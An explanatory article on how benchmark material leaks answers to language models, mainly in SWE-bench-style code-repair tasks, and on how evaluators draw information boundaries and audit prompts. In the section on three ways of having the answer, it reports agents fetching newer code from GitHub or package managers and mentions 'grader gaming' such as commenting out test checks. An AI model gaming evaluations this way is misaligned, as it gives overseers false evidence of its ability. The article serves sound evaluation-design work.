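# How evaluation material leaks answers to language models, and how to prevent it

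## What answer leakage is and how it differs from training contamination

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with checkable results, to measure what a language model can do. The score, usually the share of tasks the model gets right, is evidence of ability only if the model had to work out the answers. That condition can fail in two ways. In answer leakage, the model can see or reach information that gives away the correct output before it has finished answering. In training contamination, the task or its solution was in the model's training data, so the model may remember it. Both raise scores, but they happen at different times, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the other.

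Some of the clearest cases come from code repair, in which a model receives a real bug report and has to change a real program to fix the bug. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with 2,294 such tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a 500-task subset that software developers had screened for quality. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset in February 2026, but newer benchmarks build their tasks in much the same way. SWE-Bench Pro, as OpenAI described it in July 2026, also takes tasks from the history of code repositories and uses new tests to decide the result.

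### One repair task from start to finish

Open-source developers do much of their work in public on GitHub, a site that hosts code. A user who finds a bug reports it by opening an issue. A developer writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, which the maintainers merge into the project if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded any task in which no test went from failing to passing. They give the model what existed before the fix and hold back the fix and its tests for scoring.

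One of these tasks, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. In the issue, a user reports that Sphinx wrongly formats a section headed "Other Parameters" when the setting `napoleon_use_param` is on. The user includes a snippet of the suspect code and an example that reproduces the error. The model gets this issue text and code from the base commit, which is the version of the project saved just before the fix.

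From these, the model writes a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. The model here was SWE-Llama, which Jimenez and colleagues had trained for this kind of work. It edited the right function in the right file, but its version behaved as though `napoleon_use_param` were always on. The human developers' fix, called the gold patch, checks the setting first.

The harness then scores the patch. A harness is the software around the model that gives it the task, runs its commands and collects its answer. To score the patch, it restores the base commit, adds the test changes from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. Current harnesses do this inside a container, an isolated copy of an operating system. The tests that decide the result are called hidden tests. They are the task's oracle, the general term for whatever decides whether an output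 is correct. One of the Sphinx tests generates documentation with `napoleon_use_param` off and compares it with the expected text. SWE-Llama's patch fails that test, so the harness marks the task "not resolved".

Hidden tests come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the base commit and pass after the gold patch is applied, so they check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after it, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch must pass every test in both groups, and a missing result counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) uses the same rule, which gives no credit for a partial fix.

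*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that pass-to-pass tests come from the project's own test suite. A model that can browse the repository can read the tests already in it, so OpenAI's statement that the model does not see the tests is slightly too broad. The evaluator withholds only the new and changed tests from the pull request and the list of which tests count.

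### Three ways to have the answer

A model can remember the answer from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break because its pattern for valid names ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The gold patch replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. Given no task details except the identifier, django-11099, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a near-copy of the issue title and then the gold patch, down to the line numbers.

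To test for memory in this study, OpenAI had another model, GPT-5, write the probing questions. GPT-5 was given the gold patch, so a separate model checked that its questions did not leak too much of the answer.

The evaluator can also reveal the answer in the prompt. Developers keep discussing a bug while they fix it and afterward, so an issue page copied whole may contain the decisive condition or a link to the merged fix. To avoid giving away the solution, Jimenez and colleagues kept only comments from before the pull request's first commit.

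A model can also find the answer while it works. SWE-Llama could not, because it answered from a single prompt without tools, but an agent, meaning a model that runs commands and acts on the results over many steps, has many chances to do so. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched transcripts (full records of what agents read, wrote and executed) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On SWE-bench Verified, they found agents reading newer versions of the code on GitHub or installing a newer version with a package manager. In at least 0.1% of the transcripts, an agent succeeded this way. That share is tiny, but it is a lower bound from one organisation's runs.

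An agent may not even need the internet to find the fix. Jimenez and colleagues copied each repository with its full history, branches and tags, and the harness gets the starting code by cloning one of these copies and switching to the base commit. Switching changes the visible files but leaves the later commits, including the fix, in the clone.

The terminology is not settled. Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for answers that agents come across during a run, although nothing has contaminated the training data. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes training contamination, which happens before the run, from "solution leakage", which happens during it. The second and third routes are both answer leakage in this sense. Hamin and Edelman put cases such as an agent commenting out the checks in a test in a separate category, "grader gaming", because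 the agent passes without having the answer.

Jarmak argues against relying on stronger tests. They can expose a wrong patch, but a correct one passes whether the model worked it out, remembered it or copied it.

### Why new tasks cure only memory

The usual defence against contamination is to use tasks that are newer than the model. Every model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and Jimenez and colleagues proposed refreshing SWE-bench with issues from after that date. Jarmak writes the condition for a task *t* and a model *m* as follows:

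eligible(*t*, *m*) ⇔ first_public_at(*t*) > training_cutoff(*m*)

If a model's cutoff is June 2025, an issue that first became public in August qualifies and one from May does not, even if both enter the benchmark in September. Both the cutoff and the date an issue became public can be hard to establish. People may discuss a bug in a public chat before anyone files the issue, and a company may announce a cutoff without mentioning that it later tuned the model on newer material. Eligibility also depends on the model, so a task that qualifies for this year's model probably won't qualify for next year's.

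If a task postdates the model's training data, the model cannot have memorized the fix, but the fix still exists. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes how benchmark builders mine tasks from merged pull requests and confirm that the tests fail before the patch and pass after it. That check requires the solution, so every task built this way has a finished solution from its first day, in the project's later commits and, for a public project, on the open web. If the evaluator pastes in a comment that reveals the fix or leaves the later commits in the container, a task from last week leaks its answer just as a task from 2015 does.

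Comparing scores on old and new tasks can miss leakage entirely, because answers in the prompt would raise both sets of scores. Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on pull requests from before and after the start of 2023. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most of the other models showed similarly small differences. They took this as a promising sign that models were not simply reproducing later versions of the code. That is reasonable evidence about memorization in 2023 models, though weak because the scores were so low. It does not apply to the models of 2026, when OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

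Conversely, a sealed container with no history or internet access doesn't stop a model from recalling answers it memorized in training, since Gemini 3 Flash needed neither to reproduce the Django patch.

### When an input is legitimate

Information can help a model without being a leak, as a good bug report does. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012) defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target (whatever the model has to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". The usual working version, found in teaching material such as UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, is that an input is legitimate only if it would be available when someone needs the prediction in practice.

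In a well-known example, a classifier separated malignant skin moles from benign ones suspiciously well. In most of the training photographs of malignant moles, dermatologists had placed a small ruler beside the mole, which they did when they already suspected cancer. The classifier had learned to rely on the ruler, which isn't there when a patient first arrives for a diagnosis.

Kaufman and colleagues also recommended a "learn-predict separation", which means separating a model's training material from the cases it must predict. In their field, "leakage" means both a breach of that separation and an illegitimate input. With language models, it is useful to have two terms, "training contamination" for a breach of the separation and "answer leakage" for an illegitimate input at the time of answering.

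For a repair task, the moment of real need is when a developer has the bug report and nobody has yet written the fix. The parts of a SWE-bench task can then be sorted as follows.

| Part of the task | Field in SWE-bench | Available to that developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Code before the fix | `repo`, `base_commit` | Yes |
| Issue text | `problem_statement` | Yes, as it stood before the fix |
| Discussion before the first commit | `hints_text` | Yes, though Jimenez and colleagues left this field out of their experiments |
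| Gold patch | `patch` | No |
| New and changed tests | `test_patch` | No |
| Names of the fail-to-pass tests | `FAIL_TO_PASS` | No |
| Names of the pass-to-pass tests | `PASS_TO_PASS` | Many of the tests, but not the list |

The rule also applies to material that has no field in the dataset. It excludes a later release of the library, which did not exist yet, even if the agent installs it itself. It allows old documentation and earlier commits. It excludes the new tests while the model is working, which is the argument for delayed injection, where the tests are added only after the answer is final.

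Issues in which the user proposes a fix are harder to classify. Aleithan and colleagues called such a proposal a "solution leak" in their analysis of SWE-bench. Brand and Denain disagree because suggested fixes are common in open-source projects, and many projects ask for them in their issue templates. By the rule of availability, Brand and Denain are right if the suggestion came before the fix, because the developer would have had it too. Jarmak thinks such text may stay if the model will be given equally explicit reports in real use. But if the score is meant to show that the model can work out fixes from ordinary bug reports, even a legitimate suggestion can make the benchmark easier than readers suppose.

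### Leaks that do not state the answer

The ruler in the mole photographs was not a diagnosis. In the same way, a leak in a repair task need not contain any of the fix. Imagine that one of these four facts had slipped into the prompt for the Sphinx task:

- the file to change is `sphinx/ext/napoleon/docstring.py`;
- the function to change is `_parse_other_parameters_section`;
- with the setting off, the output must match a particular block of text;
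- the tests run with `napoleon_use_param` off as well as on.

None of these four facts is a line of the gold patch, so a reviewer who searches the prompt only for pieces of the patch would miss them all. Leaking the file and the function would not have helped SWE-Llama in this experiment, because the researchers had already supplied the file and the model found the function. The last fact could have helped it avoid its mistake, because information about the test with the setting off would have given it good reason to check the setting before changing the format. How much a leak helps therefore depends on what the model was missing.

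On other tasks, knowing where to make the change can matter a great deal. The median SWE-bench task has a codebase of about 400,000 lines, and its gold patch changes around 15 of them, usually in one function. In their main experiment, Jimenez and colleagues chose which files to show the model with an ordinary text search, and Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. When they showed it the files that the gold patch edits, it resolved 4.8%. When they cut most of the code from those files, leaving only the lines to be edited and 15 lines on either side, it resolved 5.9%. Both versions more than doubled the score without showing the model any of the fix, though part of the gain must come from having less irrelevant code to read. Jimenez and colleagues ran these versions openly, to study how models cope with long inputs.

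A single function name can determine whether a solution passes. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the human developers happened to put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue does not mention that name, but the hidden tests import it, so OpenAI points out that many valid solutions fail before any check runs. A model that had seen only the import line of the test file would have the name it needed.

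Seeing a test's expected values can matter just as much. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user opens an issue asking why the code ignores a parameter called `copy`. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose while discussing the pull request. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible for a model that has only the issue, but a model that can also see the test mostly just has to copy the warning.

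A model can also supply such fragments from memory. One Django task needs a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, a detail that appears in the release notes. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had classed them as almost impossible. Success on a task that cannot be solved from the issue text alone is a reason to check how the model got the missing detail.

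Some hidden tests reveal much less. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, a user reports that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashes, and the fail-to-pass test checks that the same call returns `2*x/(x-1)`. Showing a model that test would still break the rule, but it would add very little to the user's report.

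## Deciding what the model may see

Before running any tests, an evaluator should write an information boundary, which sets what the model may see, what the evaluator withholds, and until when. The evaluator lists every artefact that belongs to a test item, including by-products such as logs and reviewers' notes, and marks each as "given", "withheld" or "scoring only". The model gets the artefacts marked "given" at the start and never gets those marked "withheld". The harness brings in those marked "scoring only" only after the answer is final.

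### A worked example

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the 168 repair tasks in *OdinEval* from public projects written in Odin, a systems programming language. Each task record has seven parts. Under their protocol, the marks are as follows.

| Part of the record | What it holds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The documented bug report | Given |
| Base commit | The code before the fix | Given in part: the model sees only a selection of files |
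| Fix commit | The code after the fix | Withheld |
| Gold patch | The developers' change | Withheld |
| Test | A test for this particular bug | Scoring only |
| Environment | The compiler version, container and commands that suit the old code | Scoring only |
| Audit manifest | Commands, return codes, test output, reviewers' decisions and checksums | Withheld |

The model also gets instructions for formatting its patch and some permitted metadata about the repository. The model can't run anything, because Xie and colleagues generate patches and score them in separate processes. The issue's text may contain the fix even when the issue is marked as given, so the text needs a separate check.

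The audit manifest is easy to overlook, but if the model can read it, it might give away the fix even when the patch and the test are hidden. It holds the evidence that the test fails before the gold patch and passes after it, and a log from a failing test can include the expected value. For model-written tests, the manifest also holds the reviewers' reasons for thinking the old code should fail, which can come close to a diagnosis of the bug.

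Tests also need limits on what they check. When an Odin project has no usable developer test, Xie and colleagues have a model write one from the issue and the base code. They forbid tests that check exact identifiers, private details or the structure of the gold patch. Otherwise, passing a test could require information withheld from the model being evaluated, such as the function name in the pylint task. Their design also stores the prompt and every file in it so that others can check what the model saw.

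An evaluator can also leak information through the choice of what to show the model. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, had models write assertions, the lines of a test that check the result, for 36 Java bugs. They removed the original assertions from each test and did not tell the model that the test exposed a bug. The code they showed existed before the fix, but they chose which method and class to show by looking at what the fix had changed. Average accuracy was 40.4% when the model saw the method and 53.6% when it saw the whole class. Choosing the code this way probably did little harm, because a test usually names the class it exercises.

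### Supplying the right files

The models in OdinEval cannot browse the repository, so the evaluator has to choose files for them. Xie and colleagues define two ways to do this. In lexical localisation, a search program ranks the files in the base commit by how well their words match the issue, and the model gets the top few. In oracle localisation, the model gets the files that the developers' fix changed, as they stood before the fix.

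Xie and colleagues call oracle localisation an upper bound and "not a realistic deployment setting". Nobody repairing a new bug has a list of the files that the eventual fix will change. A model's score with that list estimates how well it would do if file search never failed. Subtracting its score under lexical localisation gives the drop caused by imperfect search.

They qualify the bound because a changed file may contain edits unrelated to the bug, the repair may depend on code in files that the developers didn't change, and the model still doesn't know which lines to edit. The bound therefore applies to this way of supplying files, not to repair systems in general.

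Xie and colleagues report no comparison of the two conditions. They tested six models with one fixed choice of files but do not state which choice it was. The best model, Kimi-K3, resolved 66.7% of the tasks, but a reader can't tell whether the gold patch was used to select the files it saw. The ranking of the six models is still fair because all of them got the same files, but comparing the 66.7% with a score from another benchmark would be unreliable.

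*Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) reports a similar comparison on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Only the file names in the prompt varied. The three models worked as agents and could explore the whole repository, not just the files named in the prompt.

| File names in the prompt | Tasks resolved, three models pooled |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7% |
| Predicted by a small model, Qwen4B | 48.9% |
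| Predicted by another small model, Gemma4E4B | 49.1% |
| Taken from the gold patch | 52.4% |

Providing the file names from the gold patch raised the success rate by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 10.1). Names predicted by small models produced more than half of that gain, although these models named exactly the right set of files only about half the time. The gold names show the most that better file search could contribute, which is about three points beyond the small models' predictions. Almost half of the attempts failed even with the right names, so most of the remaining difficulty is not in finding the files.

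A model that cannot search the repository depends far more on what the evaluator chooses to show it. In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the same 500 tasks as single prompts, without tools. It resolved 3.6% from the issue alone and 56.2% when the prompt included the files that the gold patch changes. Also marking the exact lines raised this only to 56.4%. The model wrote the 18 fixes that make up the 3.6% without seeing the repository, so it probably remembered the code or found enough of it quoted in the issue.

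Sepidband and colleagues also found that supplying only the files from the gold patch does not give the highest score. The score rose to 60.6% when they added files from outside the gold patch that a language model had picked as relevant. But that model had seen the true files, functions and line numbers before picking, so this condition contains more help from the solution than the plain list does.

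The gap between text search and the oracle also depends on the codebase. *KGym* (2024), a benchmark of crashes in the Linux kernel, is an extreme case, with about 50,000 files to search. At its smaller prompt size, only 1.76% of cases had every file the developers changed among the top three search results. With the top twenty results, the figure rose to 9.69%.

### Marking the faulty line

Research on repairing security vulnerabilities often goes further and shows the model exactly where the fault is. This practice, called perfect fault localisation, lets researchers study how well a model writes patches without also testing whether it can find the fault. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, suspect that it also helps the model recall the fix from its training data. Several earlier studies removed the faulty code and asked the model to fill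 the gap. If the model was trained on the fixed version, it may only have to complete a passage it remembers.

Camporese and Massacci propose a replication study to measure how much of the reported success comes from memorized fixes. They would give the model a vulnerable Java function with a marker 2, 4 or 8 lines above or below the true fault, then count the patches that pass the tests. A model that relies on the marker should rarely produce the right fix when the marker is far off. If the model has memorized the fix, the marker's position should not matter, so small and large shifts should give statistically equivalent results. They would also use rewritten versions of the functions, for which no published fix exists.

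The paper is a study plan, and its only finding comes from one example. GPT-3.5 received a nine-line function with an unsafe type conversion on line 6. The model still wrote the developers' fix when the marker for the flawed line was four lines too high, on a lone curly bracket, but it diagnosed a different flaw and wrote an incorrect patch when the marker was on the return statement.

Camporese and Massacci ask how the model could have found the developers' fix from a marked bracket without remembering it. The function is short, so a competent model may have spotted the unsafe conversion and ignored the absurd marker. Equivalent results in the planned experiment would not prove memorization either, because a model that reads the whole function carefully would also ignore the marker. The rewritten functions should be the better test.

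*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how moving the marker affects repairs. It used 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs and always showed the model the whole vulnerable function. The table gives the number of successful repairs.

| Marked line | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 52 | 44 | 46.3 |
| Exact line | 50 | 62 | 51 | 54.3 |
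| Random line within five lines of it | 41 | 51 | 49 | 47.0 |
| Random line further away | 36 | 49 | 43 | 42.7 |

An exact marker added eight repairs on average, and a badly wrong one reduced the number by between three and four. The models evidently used the marker, which is evidence that memorization does not fully explain their repairs. But they did not depend on it heavily, since they still made most of the repairs when it was in the wrong place. Each model had one attempt per vulnerability, so a difference of two or three repairs means little.

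### Evidence sentences in database questions

Evaluators also give such hints outside code repair. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The harness runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the results. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced the benchmark BIRD, which covers 95 databases and pairs its questions with "evidence", a sentence of background knowledge from expert annotators. *Dubo-SQL* (2024) gives the example of a question about the NBA, for which the evidence is that NBA refers to `lgID = "NBA"`. The model can copy that condition, including the column and value, into its query.

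In the benchmark paper's tests, GPT-4 answered about 35% of the test questions correctly without the evidence and about 55% with it. But ChatGPT, when prompted to reason step by step, gained little from the evidence or even did worse.

It is debatable whether the evidence gives the model anything it should not have. *SEED* (2025) divides the evidence into numerical reasoning, domain knowledge, synonyms, and explanations of database values. It argues that a system could work out everything except the numerical reasoning from the database's structure, description files and sample values. An analyst at work would have all of these but would still have to discover which detail matters for the question, and the evidence sentence has already picked that detail out. The list of changed files in a repair task is similar, since every file on it was available and only the selection came from the solution.

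*BIRD-History* (2026) replaces the handwritten sentence with past SQL queries, a more realistic source of the same knowledge because a company would normally have them. The system must find the useful fragments itself.

The BIRD-bench leaderboard has an "Oracle Knowledge" column that marks which entries used the hint. *Before Generation, Align it!* (2024) shows why the column is needed, because it lists scores with and without the hint separately. The paper's own system, TA-SQL with GPT-4, reached 50.58% on the development questions without the hint. An older system, DIN-SQL with GPT-4, reached 50.72% with it. In a single list, the two systems would look equally good. The human score of 92.96% is also marked as using the hint, so it's not a fair target for a system that works without it.

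Jin, Choi and colleagues found an annotation error rate of 52.8% in BIRD, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions. When they retested five systems on corrected data, the scores showed relative changes of −3% to +31%. The 20-point gain from evidence is large, but its exact size may also change on corrected data.

### Answers inside formal statements

In formal mathematics, a model writes a proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check. The proof needs a precise statement to prove, but many contest problems do not contain one because they ask the contestant to find a number or a set. The person who translates such a problem often writes the answer into the statement.

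Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible value of *xy* when *x* and *y* are real numbers and *x* + *y* = 10. A formal version might read:

For all real *x* and *y* with *x* + *y* = 10, *xy* ≤ 25, and some such pair has *xy* = 25.

The model is given the 25 that the contestant had to find. The remaining work is to notice that 100 − 4*xy* = (*x* − *y*)², which cannot be negative, and that *x* = *y* = 5 gives exactly 25. On a harder problem, the proof might be nearly all of the work, and knowing the answer would help little, but there are other problems where finding the answer is the main obstacle.

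Deleting the 25 would leave no definite statement to prove. The evaluator can instead replace it with a blank and have the model fill it in, then prove the completed statement. This moves the correct value from "given" to "scoring only" in the information boundary. The harness must also restrict what can go in the blank. Otherwise the model could enter "the largest value of *xy* for which *x* + *y* = 10", which is true but leaves almost nothing to prove. The harness can prevent this by requiring an ordinary number and comparing it with the withheld answer. If the answer is a set, the evaluator has to specify an acceptable form, since "all numbers that satisfy the condition" would leave just as little to prove.

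If the evaluator keeps the answer in the statement, the result validly measures proving ability, but it is not comparable with the score of a contestant who had to find the answer first.

### When a hint is acceptable

A hint derived from the solution is acceptable when it isolates one skill and the evaluator declares it. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used such hints to find out which missing information limits repair agents. On bug-fixing tasks from three benchmarks, agents resolved 23.2% without help, 37.1% when the prompt included the places that the gold patch edits, and 67.3% when it included the fail-to-pass tests and the command to run them. When Li and colleagues combined five kinds of hint, every pairing of model and benchmark in that experiment reached at least 97%. Although that score would be absurd on a leaderboard, here it indicates that the five hints together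 contain nearly everything an agent needs.

The same study suggests that a paraphrase of the tests isn't harmless. When Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a plain-language summary of the requirements, the benefit dropped by only 4%. They conclude that the tests help mainly by clarifying vague issues, rather than by leaking criteria that an agent could never infer. That may be right, but the summary still comes from the hidden tests, so an evaluator who withholds the tests has to withhold the summary as well.

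A score obtained with a hint is misleading when someone compares it with scores obtained without one. For example, Wei and colleagues ran three agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, first giving them the vulnerable function and then leaving them to find it.

| Agent | Repairs with the function supplied | Repairs without it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 53 | 32 |
| OpenHands | 49 | 43 |
| Claude Code | 43 | 29 |

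SWE-Agent is the best of the three agents when given the function as a hint, and OpenHands is the best without it. Subtracting a fixed amount from every assisted score would not correct for this, because the hint added 21 repairs for one agent and six for another. The study's headline result, that the best system repairs 23.0% of the vulnerabilities, comes from the assisted setting. Without the hint, the best agent repaired 18.7%.

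Clear labels prevent most of this confusion. *KGym* calls its setting with the developers' files "assisted" and its text-search setting "unassisted". Evaluators can also avoid perfect hints by supplying the output of a real search tool, mistakes included. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) did this to compare vulnerability-repair tools fairly. The search tool named the right function in only 22 of 40 cases, and the repair tools sometimes produced patches that passed the tests even when given a wrong location. Those patches are worth inspecting, because the tests may have missed something.

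Withholding information can also distort a comparison. *ExploreRepair* (2026) withheld vulnerability reports and tests that demonstrate the vulnerability, although some competing tools were designed to use them. A low score in these experiments is fair evidence of how well such a tool repairs vulnerabilities without a report, but poor evidence of how well it performs when a maintainer has one.

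## Checking the text that goes into the prompt

Someone has to read every bug report marked "given", because people often include the fix in the report. The same reader has to check that the text contains everything the hidden tests require, since careless editing can make a task impossible.

### Bug reports that contain the fix

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to count such reports. The researchers studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on a repository through typed commands, running with GPT-4. Its published results listed 286 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks as resolved, and the logs confirmed that every test had passed for 251 of them. Three authors independently compared those 251 patches with the gold patches and read the issues. They found the solution in the issue report or its comments in 82 cases (32.67%). In one SymPy issue,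 for example, the user had included the exact code needed for the fix.

Aleithan and colleagues attributed another 78 patches to weak tests. They calculated that removing both groups would lower the share of tasks resolved from 12.47% to 3.97%. That overstates the drop, because the first figure includes all 286 resolved tasks and the second includes only those left from the 251. If both figures are based on the 251, the share falls from 10.94% to 7.37% when only the leaks are removed, and to 3.97% when both groups are.

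A more serious objection concerns the paper's claim that models receive the comments on an issue, which SWE-bench stores in a field called `hints_text`. Critics replied that models never receive this field, and SWE-bench's dataset card supports them. It defines the problem statement as the title and body of the issue and lists the comments separately. Jimenez and colleagues left the field out of their experiments, and the maintainers have since said that leaderboard entries may not use it either. The appendix to the original SWE-bench paper may have caused the confusion, because it describes the problem statement as including early comments.

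A fix that appeared only in the comments therefore could not have reached the model through the prompt. Aleithan and colleagues don't say in how many of the 82 cases the fix appeared only there, so 32.67% is best treated as an upper limit. Some issue texts do contain the fix, though, as the SymPy one does.

The hand labels also contain at least one mistake. Aleithan and colleagues call a Django patch incorrect because it reverses only the keys of a dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the dictionary itself. In Python, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches do the same thing. This mistake affects the count of weak tests, but the same people labelled the leaks, so those labels may contain mistakes too.

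Aleithan (2025) revised the figures in a master's thesis of the same name. The thesis separates 57 tasks with a direct solution from 27 with only a hint, which together make up 33.47% of the 251. But it leaves the main objection unanswered, because it repeats the claim that models receive the comments and still doesn't identify which leaks appeared only in the comments.

### Taking the fix out again

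Subtracting every leaking task from a score assumes that the model would have failed all of them without the leak. Aleithan tested this with AutoCodeRover, another repair agent, using GPT-4o. Of 94 issues that the agent had solved, 64 contained a solution or a hint. Aleithan deleted this material by hand and ran the agent again, and it still solved 39 of the 64.

| What the issue had contained | Issues | Solved after the deletion |
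|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 45 | 25 |
| A direct solution only | 16 | 11 |
| Both | 3 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 37, not 39, and the thesis does not explain the difference. Either way, the agent solved more than half of these tasks without the deleted text, so subtracting all of them overcorrects. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because an agent's results vary from run to run and Aleithan had picked tasks that this agent had already solved once. A second run on the original text would have shown how many tasks it fails even with that text included.

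The higher success rate in the second row suggests, if anything, that direct solutions were the less useful kind of leak, because the agent did best on those tasks without the deleted text. Aleithan draws the opposite conclusion. There are only 16 of these tasks, so the difference may be due to chance.

The deletions were not always thorough. In one Django issue, the user reports that the program wrongly drops a sorting instruction when a database query runs over several lines, and suggests joining the lines first. Aleithan removed the suggestion but kept a sentence that names the faulty function and quotes the faulty line. In another issue, the user reports that a password-reset link still works after someone changes their email address. Aleithan removed the part about which function should include the address but kept the statement that the class responsible ignores changes of address,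 though it would be hard to describe that bug without pointing towards the fix.

Other deletions removed too much. Aleithan counted descriptions of expected behaviour as hints, although a good bug report should say what was supposed to happen. The thesis also presents SoluLeakDetector, which uses GPT-4 to find leaks and has a reported accuracy of 86%. Its instructions include an example of a direct leak, in which a Django user asks for three new cookie settings and gives their names and default values. But those names are part of the request, because without them a developer could not know to call a setting `LANGUAGE_COOKIE_SAMESITE`, and tests that use that name would fail with any other.

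Human screening can miss leaks if the reviewers are looking for a different fault. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, written for the people who screened SWE-bench Verified, focused on whether an issue gives an engineer enough information to solve it. Of the 112 SWE-bench Verified tasks that SWE-agent solved, Aleithan found 30 with a direct solution and 13 with a hint, though these counts have the same problem with comments.

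### Instructions written from the solution

Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes with a specification written for the benchmark, which lists requirements and describes any new interfaces. This gives the evaluator more control over the text, but the specification's writer can also leak the answer by copying from the reference patch or the tests.

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks and kept 642. In one of their audits, a language-model agent compared every instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running any code. Long requirement sections were a warning sign because they often transcribed the patch. A human auditor reviewed the problems the agent flagged, and software engineers then decided whether each one was real, citing the file and line that settled it. Under the engineers' rule, an instruction must state any behaviour that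 the patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it.

Dan and colleagues classed 22 tasks as leaking. Some of the instructions described the reference patch one file at a time, and others copied expected values from the tests. They repaired all 22 tasks but removed four of them before release.

One of the leaking instructions came from Tutanota, an encrypted email service. It told the agent to update the try-catch block (error-handling code) around a call to `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`, which revealed where to work and what kind of change to make. The repaired instruction describes only the required behavior. When the encryption library raises a `CryptoError`, the error must reach the rest of the program as the application's own `CryptoError`, and the part that handles credentials must convert that into a `KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError`. The agent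 now has to find where the first error gets lost. The instruction still names the errors, but an engineer would need those names to know which errors the program should produce.

The engineers also rejected 26 leak flags, more than for any other type of defect, probably because a good instruction has to overlap with the tests. If a test requires a particular error message, the instruction has to quote it, and a program that looks for shared text will flag the quotation. Automatic comparison is an easy way to find passages worth reading, but deleting everything it flagged would have damaged many sound tasks.

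### Instructions that leave out a requirement

Dan and colleagues found the opposite mistake far more often, in 141 tasks whose tests demanded something the instruction never stated. They repaired 119 of these tasks and discarded 22. The imbalance may partly reflect a second audit that examined only failed runs. That audit could find missing requirements, which make good solutions fail, but was unlikely to notice leaks because they make runs pass.

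The omission can be small, as in a task from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security vulnerabilities. The agent had to add support for listing the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the instruction said to use the name of its folder. Two of the tested agents did this and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending, a step the instruction did not mention. No agent had solved this task before Dan and colleagues repaired the instruction to say that the ending should be removed and that fields the program cannot read should be empty. All five systems in their comparison then solved it.

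Most of the 119 repairs were short additions of this kind, such as an exact value, a piece of text, an ordering or a function's signature. Some omissions can't be repaired this way. If a test checks how the developers happened to write their patch, an instruction that covered what the test checks would have to describe the patch. Dan and colleagues discarded those tasks and never changed a test to match an instruction.

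Automatic filters miss some omissions. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude tasks whose tests call a function that only the gold patch creates. They looked for import errors when the tests ran on the old code. The pylint task that requires a function called `get_annotation` fails with such an error, but it still reached SWE-bench Verified.

Information can also go missing when someone assembles the prompt. OpenAI describes a SymPy pull request that fixed three issues with a function for finding modular roots. The task description contains only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two. Jimenez and colleagues had intended to join the text of every issue that a pull request resolves, so comparing the issue numbers in the pull request with those in the prompt would have revealed the two missing issues.

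Dan and colleagues used blind re-implementation to check whether a repaired instruction was complete. They gave the new text to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch. The engineer wrote a solution from the text, and the repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Someone who already knows the solution can't judge the wording well, because they fill in missing details without noticing.

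A model could check the instruction more cheaply than a human engineer, and *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark, used trial runs by models to check its changes. But if the model has memorized the project, a pass is only weak evidence that the instruction was complete. An engineer might know the project too, but is less likely to remember a particular patch.

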